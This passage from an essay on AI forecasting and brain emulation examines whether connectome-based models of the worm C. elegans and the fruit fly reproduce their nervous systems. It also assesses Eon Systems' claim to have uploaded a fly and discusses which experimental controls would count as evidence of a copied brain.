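People who hold this view don't see slow progress on emulating the worm as a problem for it, because they think engineers can match a brain without copying it. Yudkowsky says in the dialogue that uploading a human might well require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters in great detail, but he finds it absurd to conclude that intelligence itself requires such a simulation.

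The slow progress on emulating the worm isn't strong evidence for this view, though, because the view fits fast progress equally well. If someone had emulated the worm in 1995, Yudkowsky could just as easily have said that this didn't show when AGI would arrive.

The worm does illustrate his complaint about hardware. Anyone forecasting from computing power alone would have expected a worm emulation to arrive decades ago, because they would not have accounted for the missing measurements. But people training an AI don't need those measurements, so the example shows only that the kind of failure he describes can happen.

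A better test would use machines built to match an animal's abilities without copying the animal. Yudkowsky suggested one when he said that if brain-scale computing were enough, supercomputers should already match the agility and vision of spiders better than they do. Karnofsky saw insect-like abilities appearing at about the expected level of compute. They drew opposite conclusions about small animals, and neither gave a measurement of what a spider or an insect can do.

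### Why did scaling work so regularly?

If computation is as poor a guide as watts, it is surprising that adding more of it improved AI so predictably. Yudkowsky gave a partial explanation in 2021, when he accepted that deep learning could absorb more and more compute with no obvious limit yet, but called this a recent and unusual property of one method. The regularity would then be a fact about neural networks that people discovered by training them, so it would need no support from biology and wouldn't show how much compute AGI requires.

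Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested why progress might stay regular even when methods change. Each algorithm has a range over which extra compute helps, beyond which returns fall sharply. New algorithms mostly extend that range. If researchers find them soon after the hardware becomes available, progress will seem to follow compute even though it also depends on the discoveries.

If that explanation is right, knowledge grows much more predictably than Yudkowsky allowed. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged that the shift in methods Yudkowsky expected had not come by early 2026. Models have also gone far beyond GPT-4, but with new kinds of training, so nobody has cleanly tested Yudkowsky's guess about where the original design would stop improving.

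Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Xu, worked out that his model would justify using biology as an upper bound, but not as a median. Suppose engineers always find nearly the best algorithm for the compute they have. If evolution also found the best one, engineers will match the brain when they reach its level of compute, and if evolution did worse, they will match it earlier. Kosoy then asked which biological quantity should set the bound. Machines had already passed Moravec's figure for running a brain without becoming as intelligent as people. Cotra's lifetime anchor would give a very early date, and her evolution anchor a much later one.

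## Does wiring determine function? Evidence from the worm

Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986. If wiring determined function, a fast enough computer should have been able to emulate the animal long ago. The obstacle could be too little computing power, too little data, or too little understanding of which data matter. The answer matters to forecasters because a shortage of computing power would suggest that small brains do far more computation than their neuron counts imply, while a shortage of data would reveal very little about computation.

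### Running the worm is cheap

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second, using models that treat the cell as a single point or divide it into five compartments. At the higher figure, a worm's 300 neurons would need

300 × 4 million = 1.2 billion FLOP per second.

A gaming graphics card can do more than 10 trillion FLOP per second, thousands of times as many. The survey's web edition gives a much higher total for the mouse, or roughly 100 million FLOP per second per neuron. Even at that rate, the worm would need only 30 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the card can do.

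Modellers already simulate the whole network in some detail. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* (2023) uses a model with all 302 neurons, each divided into compartments, and 6,702 synapses. The model runs in NEURON, a standard simulation program.

Finding the right parameters takes more computing than running the model once, because a program has to rerun the model after every adjustment, but this is feasible too. In 2025, *Jaxley* used gradient descent to set about 106,000 parameters in a network of detailed neuron models, training it to recognise handwritten digits. The resulting values worked for that task, but they were not those of any particular animal.

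### What the map leaves out

The images behind a connectome don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so modellers usually infer this from genes, by checking which transmitters the sending cell makes and which receptors the receiving cell has. The inference can be wrong. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the neuron AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate but excites it, because AFD also signals with a peptide. *Explanatory power of C elegans neural models*, a LessWrong post, argues that as long as modellers don't know which synapses excite and which inhibit, their explanations of how the worm moves are weak and highly uncertain.

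A modeller also needs to know how each cell's membrane stores charge and which ion channels it contains, since these affect how quickly the cell responds and whether it spikes. Biologists have only some of these measurements for much of the worm's nervous system. Models of the whole network mostly use simplified equations. According to *Biophysical modeling of the whole-cell dynamics of C. elegans motor and interneurons* (2024), these equations leave out much of what single cells do.

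Many signals bypass the synapses. Worms make more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift from the cell that releases them to other cells. Researchers have tested which peptides activate which receptors and found 461 matching pairs. Some peptides activate several receptors, and some receptors respond to several peptides. The effects can take from seconds to hours. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

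Including them wouldn't strain a computer. Suppose every neuron could signal to every other through all 461 pairs, which is far more than the real number of routes. That would make 461 × 300 × 300, or about 41 million links. Updating each link ten times a second, with ten operations each time, would take about 4 billion FLOP per second. The hard part is finding which links exist and how strong they are.

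Chemical signals can also change what a fixed set of connections does. In a study described by MIT News in April 2026, researchers imaged worms' neurons as the animals steered towards smells they like and away from ones they dislike. The worms need tyramine, their counterpart of adrenaline, to switch from one movement to the next. Without it, a worm gets stuck in reverse or fails to make the turn it had planned, according to Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*. Learning changes the network more permanently, by altering the synapses and the cells' own properties.

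The map also varies from worm to worm. The same neurons touch each other in nearly every animal, but even among hermaphrodites of the same age, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ. Nobody knows yet how much this matters. The variable connections may mostly be weak ones that contribute little, or each worm may compensate elsewhere for its odd wiring. In the second case, a model that combines one worm's wiring with recordings from another could misrepresent both.

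This variation makes Kaufman's test of trained worms harder to run, because researchers would have to separate the effects of training from differences the worms already had.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues tested how well the map predicts where signals go. They held 113 worms still and used a focused laser to activate one neuron at a time, for up to half a second, while watching how the other neurons responded. They moved to another neuron every 30 seconds. The pooled results cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

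A pair of neurons counted as functionally connected if activating one reliably changed the activity of the other, by any route. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met the strict statistical standard. Many of the rest could not be classified either way because the worms' responses varied too much from trial to trial.

The map helped somewhat to predict which pairs of neurons were functionally connected. The chance was higher for pairs with a direct synapse and fell as the shortest path through the map grew longer. But in a large share of the pairs with a direct synapse, activating one neuron reliably had no effect on the other.

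Signals can take indirect paths, so counting synapses between two cells isn't a fair test of the map. The team therefore built a connectome-constrained model that includes every path. They took the connection strengths from the map and the signs from gene data, made common assumptions about timing, and simulated the experiment. When they compared the predicted sizes of the responses with the measured ones, R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

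Next, the team chose the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections that were missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor. If only the strengths and signs had been missing, this should have brought the model close to the data. The model's other simplifications may explain part of the remaining mismatch, but the team also found signals that the map doesn't contain.

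The team found signals that travel outside synapses by repeating the measurements in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing peptides and some other chemicals this way. Signals in the mutants matched the wiring somewhat better than those in normal worms. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The team identified 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only outside synapses, sometimes in less than a second, so peptides do more than slowly adjust the worm's general state.

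The team also predicted which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms more accurately from the measured responses than from either raw synapse counts or the model built on the connectome.

The experiment has weaknesses. The genes that made the worms' neurons respond to light also slowed their crawling to about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their signals may not be normal either. The poor fit also depends partly on the model's assumptions about timing. But the synapses with no measurable effect and the responses to RID don't depend on the model, and they are enough to show that the worm's wiring constrains its function without determining it.

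Randi and colleagues suggest that peptide signaling may suit the worm especially well because the worm is so small, and that peptides might act more slowly or weakly over the longer distances in a mammal's brain. If so, a mouse's wiring could be a better guide to its function than a worm's is, and it is less obvious that the worm is the easiest brain to emulate first.

### Models that move like worms

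A modeller who lacks measurements can fit the model instead, searching for values that make it behave correctly, as the Hiroshima team did in 2004 for the circuits that control the worm's movement. Fitting is flexible enough that researchers have since trained a network with a worm's wiring to drive a simulated fly's body.

The OpenWorm project tried to build up from the biology instead. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a modular design that combines simulated neurons with a simulated soft body. Contributors could add new measurements to it, but few arrived. Biologists had recorded only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers borrowed values from related channels in other animals. They also didn't know how much detail they needed. *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) therefore presents a tool that generates the network at several levels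 of detail, so that people can compare them.

In OpenWorm's 2018 version, the neurons drove the body but received no sensory signals from it. The virtual worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a smell, seek out a temperature or learn. According to an article in Asterisk, the project has made no substantial progress towards a true whole-brain simulation in ten years because of a lack of data. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* now includes the peptide and receptor data, and single-cell recordings for checking the model's neurons.

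BAAIWorm, published in 2024, is a more complete attempt. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons, dividing them into compartments less than two micrometres long and including 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive a body with 96 muscles, and what the body senses affects the neurons. The virtual worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag.

The modellers checked only five neurons against electrode recordings and gave the others parameters according to their function. They then used a program to choose synaptic properties that reproduced recorded activity, without strictly requiring each synapse to match its known transmitter. Finally, they compared how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated in the model and in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, which means that a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to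 1. Since the program had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, this figure mainly measures how well the tuning worked, not how well the model predicts new data.

BAAIWorm models fewer than half of the worm's neurons, so it also falls well short of a minimal brain emulation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one behavioural regime, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

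Some newer work uses harder tests. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, models a core group of neurons involved in choosing between forward and backward movement. It stimulates the simulated neurons one at a time and compares the results with Randi and colleagues' measurements. This is a better check than watching the model crawl because it tests how the neurons affect each other.

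*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) models a worm's movements without using the connections between its neurons. The model predicts movements from neural recordings that the researchers had withheld from training. Each experiment records only some of the neurons, so the researchers treated the neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. This simplification works for predicting movement, and it makes the model a clear case of simulation rather than emulation.

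### How much data would prediction take?

Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, also left the wiring out of their models. They combined eight public datasets of calcium recordings from 284 worms, some crawling, some held still and some asleep. They trained several kinds of neural network on the first half of each recording to predict activity one time step (about two-thirds of a second) ahead, and tested them on the second half.

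Only the recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, clearly beat the baseline of predicting that every neuron will stay exactly as it is. More data helped every kind of network. For the best of them, error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.65, so doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57.

Simeon and colleagues concluded that collecting more recordings would be worthwhile, but their networks could not predict activity far ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues used the trend to estimate what that would take. They put the current limit at about 20 steps, or 13 seconds, and asked how much data it would take to reach 180 steps, or two minutes. If predicting nine times as far requires an error nine times smaller, the data must grow by a factor of

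9<sup>1/0.65</sup> ≈ 29.

That is about thirty times the present amount, or roughly 8,400 worms. The estimate is sensitive to the slope. The worst network had an exponent of −0.40, which would raise the factor to 243 and the number of worms to about 69,000.

The weakest step is the assumption that a ninefold drop in error allows predictions nine times as far ahead. In many systems, including the weather, small errors grow exponentially, so each halving of the initial error adds only the same few steps to the forecast. If the worm's nervous system behaves like that, thirty times the data would be far too little. The networks also received no information about what the worms were sensing, and it is impossible to predict from past activity alone that a worm is about to bump into something.

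Still, 8,400 worms is a manageable number. One microscope setup in the plan by Haspel and colleagues would process that many in about two months, although the worms in that plan would be paralysed. Computing power is not an obstacle either, since Simeon and colleagues trained their networks on a single graphics processor.

### Why different models can fit the same recordings

Even a very large set of recordings may not reveal how the neurons affect each other. Suppose neuron C receives signals from neurons A and B, and its response is *a* times A's activity plus *b* times B's. Suppose also that A and B are always equally active, as left and right partners in the worm often nearly are. If C's response is always three times their activity, a modeller learns that *a* + *b* = 3, and nothing else. All these settings fit the recordings perfectly:

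| *a* | *b* | C's response when A and B are both at 1 | C's response when only A is at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | −2 | 3 | 5 |

B excites C in some settings, inhibits it in others, and has no effect in the rest. Recording the same worms for longer won't help if the activity of A and B always rises and falls together, but activating A alone answers the question.

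The worm has thousands of synapses, and each cell has its own internal properties, so the same ambiguity arises on a much larger scale. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) studies networks that keep the same wiring while the neurons' internal parameters vary. Neurons with very different parameters can behave identically in isolation but respond differently to the same disturbance. A model that matches normal activity can therefore fail to predict the effect of a drug or of removing a cell.

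Some of this ambiguity may exist in the animal itself. *Statistical data assimilation for estimating electrophysiology simultaneously with connectivity* (2017) points out that one parameter in a real network may adjust to offset a change in another, so that the network's activity stays the same. There may therefore be no single correct set of parameter values for the worm, and modellers would do better to look for all the sets that work. Haspel and colleagues allow for this by asking for a thousand simulated worms that vary as real ones do.

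Theory also gives some grounds for optimism. According to a summary in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a fixed wiring diagram allows many different patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can narrow them down. The best worm recordings already cover about half the neurons. However, the worm's wiring diagram omits some of the routes that signals can take, which makes it less useful for this purpose.

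In the meantime, modellers can check whether their conclusions hold across a range of plausible parameter values, as *ApproxBrain* (2026) proposes. It warns that a finding from one fit of a connectome-constrained model may be an artefact of that fit. It also considers pairs of neurons where the network can function without either one but not without both. Experiments on one neuron at a time would miss such pairs.

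### An experiment that would settle the question

The evidence so far rules out a lack of computing power as the cause of slow progress and points to missing data. A lack of understanding could also be a cause, because researchers need to understand the system to decide which data to collect. For years modellers mostly wanted the signs and strengths of synapses, but Randi and colleagues' fitted model suggests that even the best values would not have been enough.

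Existing proposals contain most of what a decisive experiment needs. With the data that Boyden and Körding want to collect, all from the same worms, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Build one model from the wiring alone, another that adds the measured properties of each cell, and another that adds peptides as well.
2. Build a control with shuffled wiring, keeping the same number of connections and the same freedom to adjust parameters.
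3. Fit all the models to responses recorded while stimulating one neuron at a time.
4. Use them to predict what will happen in worms they were not fitted to when someone activates several neurons at once, silences a cell or blocks the release of peptides.
5. Compare the errors with the differences between real worms.

If the fullest model's predictions differ from a real worm no more than two real worms differ from each other, the obstacle was data, and the simplest model that does as well will show which data mattered. If the shuffled network does equally well, its success comes from the fitting, and the wiring contributes little. If every model fails despite accurate measurements, biologists are missing something that isn't on their list, and the view that brains are harder to copy than their size suggests will be much better supported than it is now.

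A model could pass all of this and still be unable to learn. Only a test like Kaufman's would show whether it can.

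## Does lifelike behaviour show that a brain was copied? Evidence from the fly

The worm's wiring has been a poor guide to where its signals go, but the fly's has been a better one, at least in a few circuits that biologists already knew well. That success encouraged a company to make a much bolder claim in 2026, that it had uploaded a fly.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain. Each is a point neuron, which has no shape and fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above its resting level. All have the same electrical properties. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the transmitter that the sending cell probably uses. The model's only free parameter is a constant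 that converts synapse counts into voltage, and the team didn't train the model on any behaviour.

To make a prediction, the team switched on a group of sensory neurons in the model and looked at which other neurons fired. Sugar-sensing neurons, for example, activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The largest test covered 106 cell types from the brain's feeding region. The team activated each type with light in living flies and compared whether the proboscis extended with whether MN9 fired in the model.

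| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis didn't extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types had any effect, so a model that always predicted "no extension" would have been right about 87 per cent of them. The positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct. Of all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Excluding this screen, the figure was 84 per cent.

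Some predictions depended on more than the number of synapses between two cells. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that can trigger grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. The wiring mattered, because sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random.

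The model's failures are also informative. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect. In real flies, activating the inhibitory cell type Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. The model did not predict this. It also failed on Usnea, a cell type that seems to signal with neuropeptides. Like the worm's wiring diagram, the model omits neuropeptide signalling.

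In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simulated a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. Neurons of the same type have the same properties, which left 734 unknown parameters. The team set these by training the network to judge motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons.

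The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the best ones with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists already know whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light that is getting brighter or darker. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion. This success depended on both the wiring and the training. A network with the real wiring but random parameters predicted brightness preferences well but motion preferences poorly. A trained network with only a rough map of which cell types connect predicted both poorly.

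The 50 versions also show that a network can do the task well with the wrong mechanism. In real flies, T4c cells detect upward motion. The model's T4c cells did so in one cluster of versions, but in another they preferred downward motion, because two of the cell types that feed them had swapped roles. Both clusters had exactly the same wiring, and their average errors on the task were 5.297 and 5.316, a difference of only 0.4 per cent.

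Some neuroscientists doubt that the method works at the level of individual cells. According to The Transmitter, Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford found that cell types with similar connections didn't necessarily respond alike. Clandinin compares connectome simulations to a pointillist painting, which makes sense as a whole but not one dot at a time.

### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

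In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats, while a picture of a brain flickers beside it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

The fly's body was not new. It is the second version of NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real one. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* explains that a group at the Swiss university published the first version in 2022 and later added virtual eyes and antennae. Eon connected this body to Shiu and colleagues' brain model. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop with four steps:

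1. Something happens to the body, such as dust landing on its antennae or sugar touching a leg, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few neurons that Eon picked by hand. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. The neuron oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and others start grooming. MN9 starts feeding.
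4. Controllers that already imitate real flies turn these signals into movements for the next 15 milliseconds, which changes what the body senses.

So the brain model affects when the fly walks, turns or grooms, but the controllers determine how it moves. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control much of that movement, and Eon's fly includes none of them.

Eon was open about most of this in its technical account. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. The company chose the links between neurons and movements "somewhat arbitrarily". Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, and 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. The visual activity from Lappalainen and colleagues' network is "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The company wrote that its results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's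 behaviour.

Neuroscientists objected that the video couldn't support the claim of an upload. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body programmed to balance and walk will hide a brain model's mistakes, so even a random signal could look like fly behaviour. A short script could probably produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Ken Hayworth, who had discussed the worm with Kaufman in 2011, called the video misleading. He said the main thing biologists lack is a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that a true fly upload is probably years to decades away.

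The company's accuracy figures may not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. A launch announcement reprinted by Human Progress credits the brain model with 95 per cent accuracy in predicting motor behaviour. Andregg later mentioned "91% behavior accuracy", a figure that the reporter for The Verge couldn't make sense of. The two figures match Shiu and colleagues' results for the 106 cell types and for all 164 predictions, respectively. If they come from there, they describe the brain model before it had a body.

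Andregg replied to the critics that uploading comes in levels. That is reasonable in principle, since a model can match a real brain more or less closely. But if any model built on a connectome counts as a partial upload, Shiu and colleagues had already made one in 2024, without a body. Their model meets most of Zanichelli and colleagues' conditions for a minimal brain emulation, but it doesn't represent the diversity of cell types, and adding a body didn't change that.

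A better argument for rough copies is that artificial networks keep working when engineers delete some of their connections or add noise, so brains may tolerate errors too. But those errors are random and tend to cancel. Leaving out neuropeptides is a systematic error that affects many cells at once, and a model without them might behave normally until it reached a situation in which they mattered.

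In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The digital sphinx in that headline is a virtual fly with the nervous system of a worm. Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues started work on it in December 2025 and finished it in a hurry to respond to Eon after Eon's video came out.

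Their brain model has all 302 of the worm's neurons, and they set the strengths and signs of its connections the same way Shiu and colleagues did. They didn't train any part of the model. The fly's body has 148 sensors that report the angles of its legs and body and how these are changing. The team fed the sensors' signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random, untrained connections, so a neuron that detects smells in a real worm might receive the angle of a fly's knee.

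Only the decoder learned. This is an artificial neural network that the team placed between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, where it turns the activity of the motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the six legs. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network towards whatever earns more reward, and rewarded it for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

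The sphinx walks with the leg coordination and joint angles of a real fly. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The simulated neurons fire in regular cycles only because the moving legs send them cyclic signals. Brunton's team concluded that the worm's connectome only provided activity rich enough for the decoder to use, and that a randomly connected network would do equally well.

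A little algebra shows why behaviour can't settle what is happening inside such a model. Suppose a perfect copy of a fly's nervous system has activity *x*, and a decoder *D* turns it into movement *Dx*. Now scramble the activity with any reversible mixture *S*, so that every neuron does something different, and replace the decoder with *DS*<sup>−1</sup>. The movement is then

*DS*<sup>−1</sup>(*Sx*) = *Dx*,

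exactly as before. If the decoder is free to adapt, a perfect copy and a scrambled one can walk identically. Real decoders aren't simple matrices, but being more flexible only makes the problem worse.

The sphinx shows that realistic walking would have been possible even if Eon's brain model had been badly wrong. It doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because Eon picked its descending neurons for roles that biologists had found in experiments, whereas the sphinx's connections were deliberately arbitrary. A virtual fly doesn't need a connectome at all. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, flies and steers by sight, controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies.

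The same problem came up in September 2026, when the male fly's map inspired videos of "fly brains" playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. That map includes the nerve cord, which fills one of the gaps in Eon's model. But Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demos with available code didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player could play only the one track it had learned, and it hardly used its visual input. In other demos, the behaviour came from a flexible trained network on top of the connectome.

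### Does real wiring beat shuffled wiring?

An obvious check is to shuffle the connectome and see whether the behaviour gets worse. A few weeks before Eon's video, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University reported that it does. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, they trained a network with the fly brain's wiring to control the same virtual body that the sphinx used.

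Each neuron in the network holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage. At every step, the numbers pass along the connections, and a small trained network, shared by all the neurons, updates them. Another trained network turns the result into movements. The system first learned to imitate an ordinary network that could already control walking, and then improved through reinforcement learning.

Jin and colleagues compared it with a completely random network, an ordinary artificial network with no connectome, and a rewired network in which every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections but gets new partners. The table gives the fly's average heading error in degrees. Its second row comes from a separate test in which the team removed the differences in strength and sign between the fly's connections.

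| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning, 4 rad/s | Turning, 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with strengths and signs | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random, all connections equal | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

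The fly's wiring scores best in every column, but the paper's main comparison, between the first and third rows, overstates its advantage, because the fly network had connection strengths and signs and the rewired one didn't. When neither has them, the fly wiring's advantage in the sharpest turns falls from 39 to 19 per cent. The network that supplied the walking demonstrations had the same number and size of layers as the ordinary network, so a network like that can evidently do the task. The ordinary network's worse score may therefore be due to the way Jin and colleagues trained it.

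A low error also doesn't mean that the network works like a fly's brain. The network treats glutamate as an excitatory transmitter, although glutamate usually inhibits in the fly's brain. As a result, many connections in the best controller probably have the wrong sign. The experiment is decent evidence that the fly's wiring is a useful starting point for learning to control a fly's body, but it isn't evidence that the brain was copied. Jin and colleagues present their network as a controller rather than an upload.

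Other comparisons have found less benefit from the real wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tested the network from Lappalainen and colleagues' study against a random one. When both started from parameters already trained on the real wiring, the real network had an error of 0.51 after five training steps and the random one 0.70. When both started from the same random parameters, the difference vanished. A head start in training can therefore look like an advantage of the wiring, but training stopped after ten steps, so the wiring might still matter later. Dhiman also tried a rewired control, but it used only 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections, which would leave roughly 70 per cent of them in place.

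The result can also depend on what the control shuffles. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports a comparison whose outcome depended on how the control treated the boundary between sensory and motor neurons.

Even a well-shuffled control can mislead if the modellers chose the unmeasured properties of the neurons to suit the real wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, compared three ways of choosing them:

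- tune them until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled wiring
- tune them separately for each wiring
- tune them separately, but only within the range that measurements from living flies allow

In a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, memory was 9 percentage points more accurate with the real output wiring than with a shuffled version under the first two methods, but 9 points less accurate under the third. The result depended on which subtypes of cell were active. When Liu set their proportions to the values that imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be flawed, and its earlier advantage over the shuffled version meant little. Some advantages held up under every method Liu tried, including the advantage of separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment.

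The fly's compass circuit shows how a test of performance can miss a difference in mechanism. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) summarises an experiment in which networks had to remember which way the fly was facing. The network with the real wiring was off by 1.7 degrees and beat 24 of 30 rewired versions, which isn't enough to rule out luck. In a harder version of the task that required tracking turns, all 30 rewired networks did better than the real one. But a pilot study suggests that heavily shuffled networks store the heading on a deformed loop of activity instead of the round ring that the real wiring produces. Liu looked for a lasting "bump" of activity like the one in a real fly's compass, and found that only the real layout sustained it.

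A wiring advantage can also appear on tasks that no fly performs. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes networks with the male fly's wiring that learned addition and language. According to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), they beat rewired controls on both. The same article mentions a study of another computing task where the fly's wiring had no consistent advantage. If the result for addition holds up, it is interesting to AI designers, but it can't be evidence that anyone has copied what a fly does.

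### Which controls would count as proof

Beating shuffled wiring is therefore only a first hurdle. To show that a virtual fly contains a copied brain, its makers would need to do roughly the following:

1. Keep the body and the connections to it fixed, and replace the brain model with rewired fly brains, a worm's connectome and a simple script. Tune each replacement as carefully as the original. If the fly still behaves normally, the brain model wasn't responsible for the behaviour.
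2. Connect the brain to the body as measurements dictate, with real sensory neurons going in and motor neurons going out. No trained decoder should be able to make up for mistakes.
3. Compare the activity of the simulated neurons with recordings that the makers didn't use to build the model, both while flies are doing something and while they are resting.
4. Predict the effects of silencing or activating neurons in living flies, as in the experiment outlined for the worm.

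The last two tests matter most because they concern the causes of behaviour. Most of Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions also concern causes, so their paper is much better evidence of a partly accurate copy than Eon's video. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that an upload should have a real fly's internal compass and change its responses when its internal state changes.

Nobody has passed all four tests with a whole fly. The second test is probably the hardest right now, because biologists still have to work out what thousands of sensory and motor neurons connect to in the body. Brunton's team is optimistic that careful work on these connections will eventually produce a virtual animal worth experimenting on.

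### How much a lifelike video should change a forecast

More videos like Eon's are likely. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse's brain within two years. If a virtual mouse runs convincingly through a maze in 2028, should anyone expect human emulation sooner?

How strongly lifelike behaviour suggests that a brain was copied depends on how often an unfaithful model would look just as good. In a made-up example, a forecaster thinks the mouse has a 5 per cent chance of containing a faithful emulation. A faithful emulation would move realistically 95 per cent of the time, and an unfaithful one with a trained body 90 per cent of the time. Watching the video raises the forecaster's probability only to 5.3 per cent. If the model instead correctly predicted the effects of silencing neurons, a test that unfaithful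 models pass perhaps 10 per cent of the time, the probability would rise to 33 per cent.

For AI forecasts, the virtual flies support the view that training can produce a brain's abilities without a copy of the brain. The Janelia fly and the sphinx both walk well, although one has no connectome and the other has the wrong one. But walking is a fairly easy case, because the virtual flies could be trained to imitate recordings of real ones. A living fly also courts, learns and navigates without being shown the right movements. Success at walking doesn't show that these other abilities, let alone a person's, would be as easy to reproduce.

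The trained decoder was mostly responsible for the sphinx's walking, so the sphinx also doesn't show that 302 neurons are enough to walk like a fly. An estimate of how much compute an insect's abilities take, if it is based on a virtual fly, should include the decoder and the compute used to train it as well as the simulated brain.

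## How much machine compute equals a piece of nervous system

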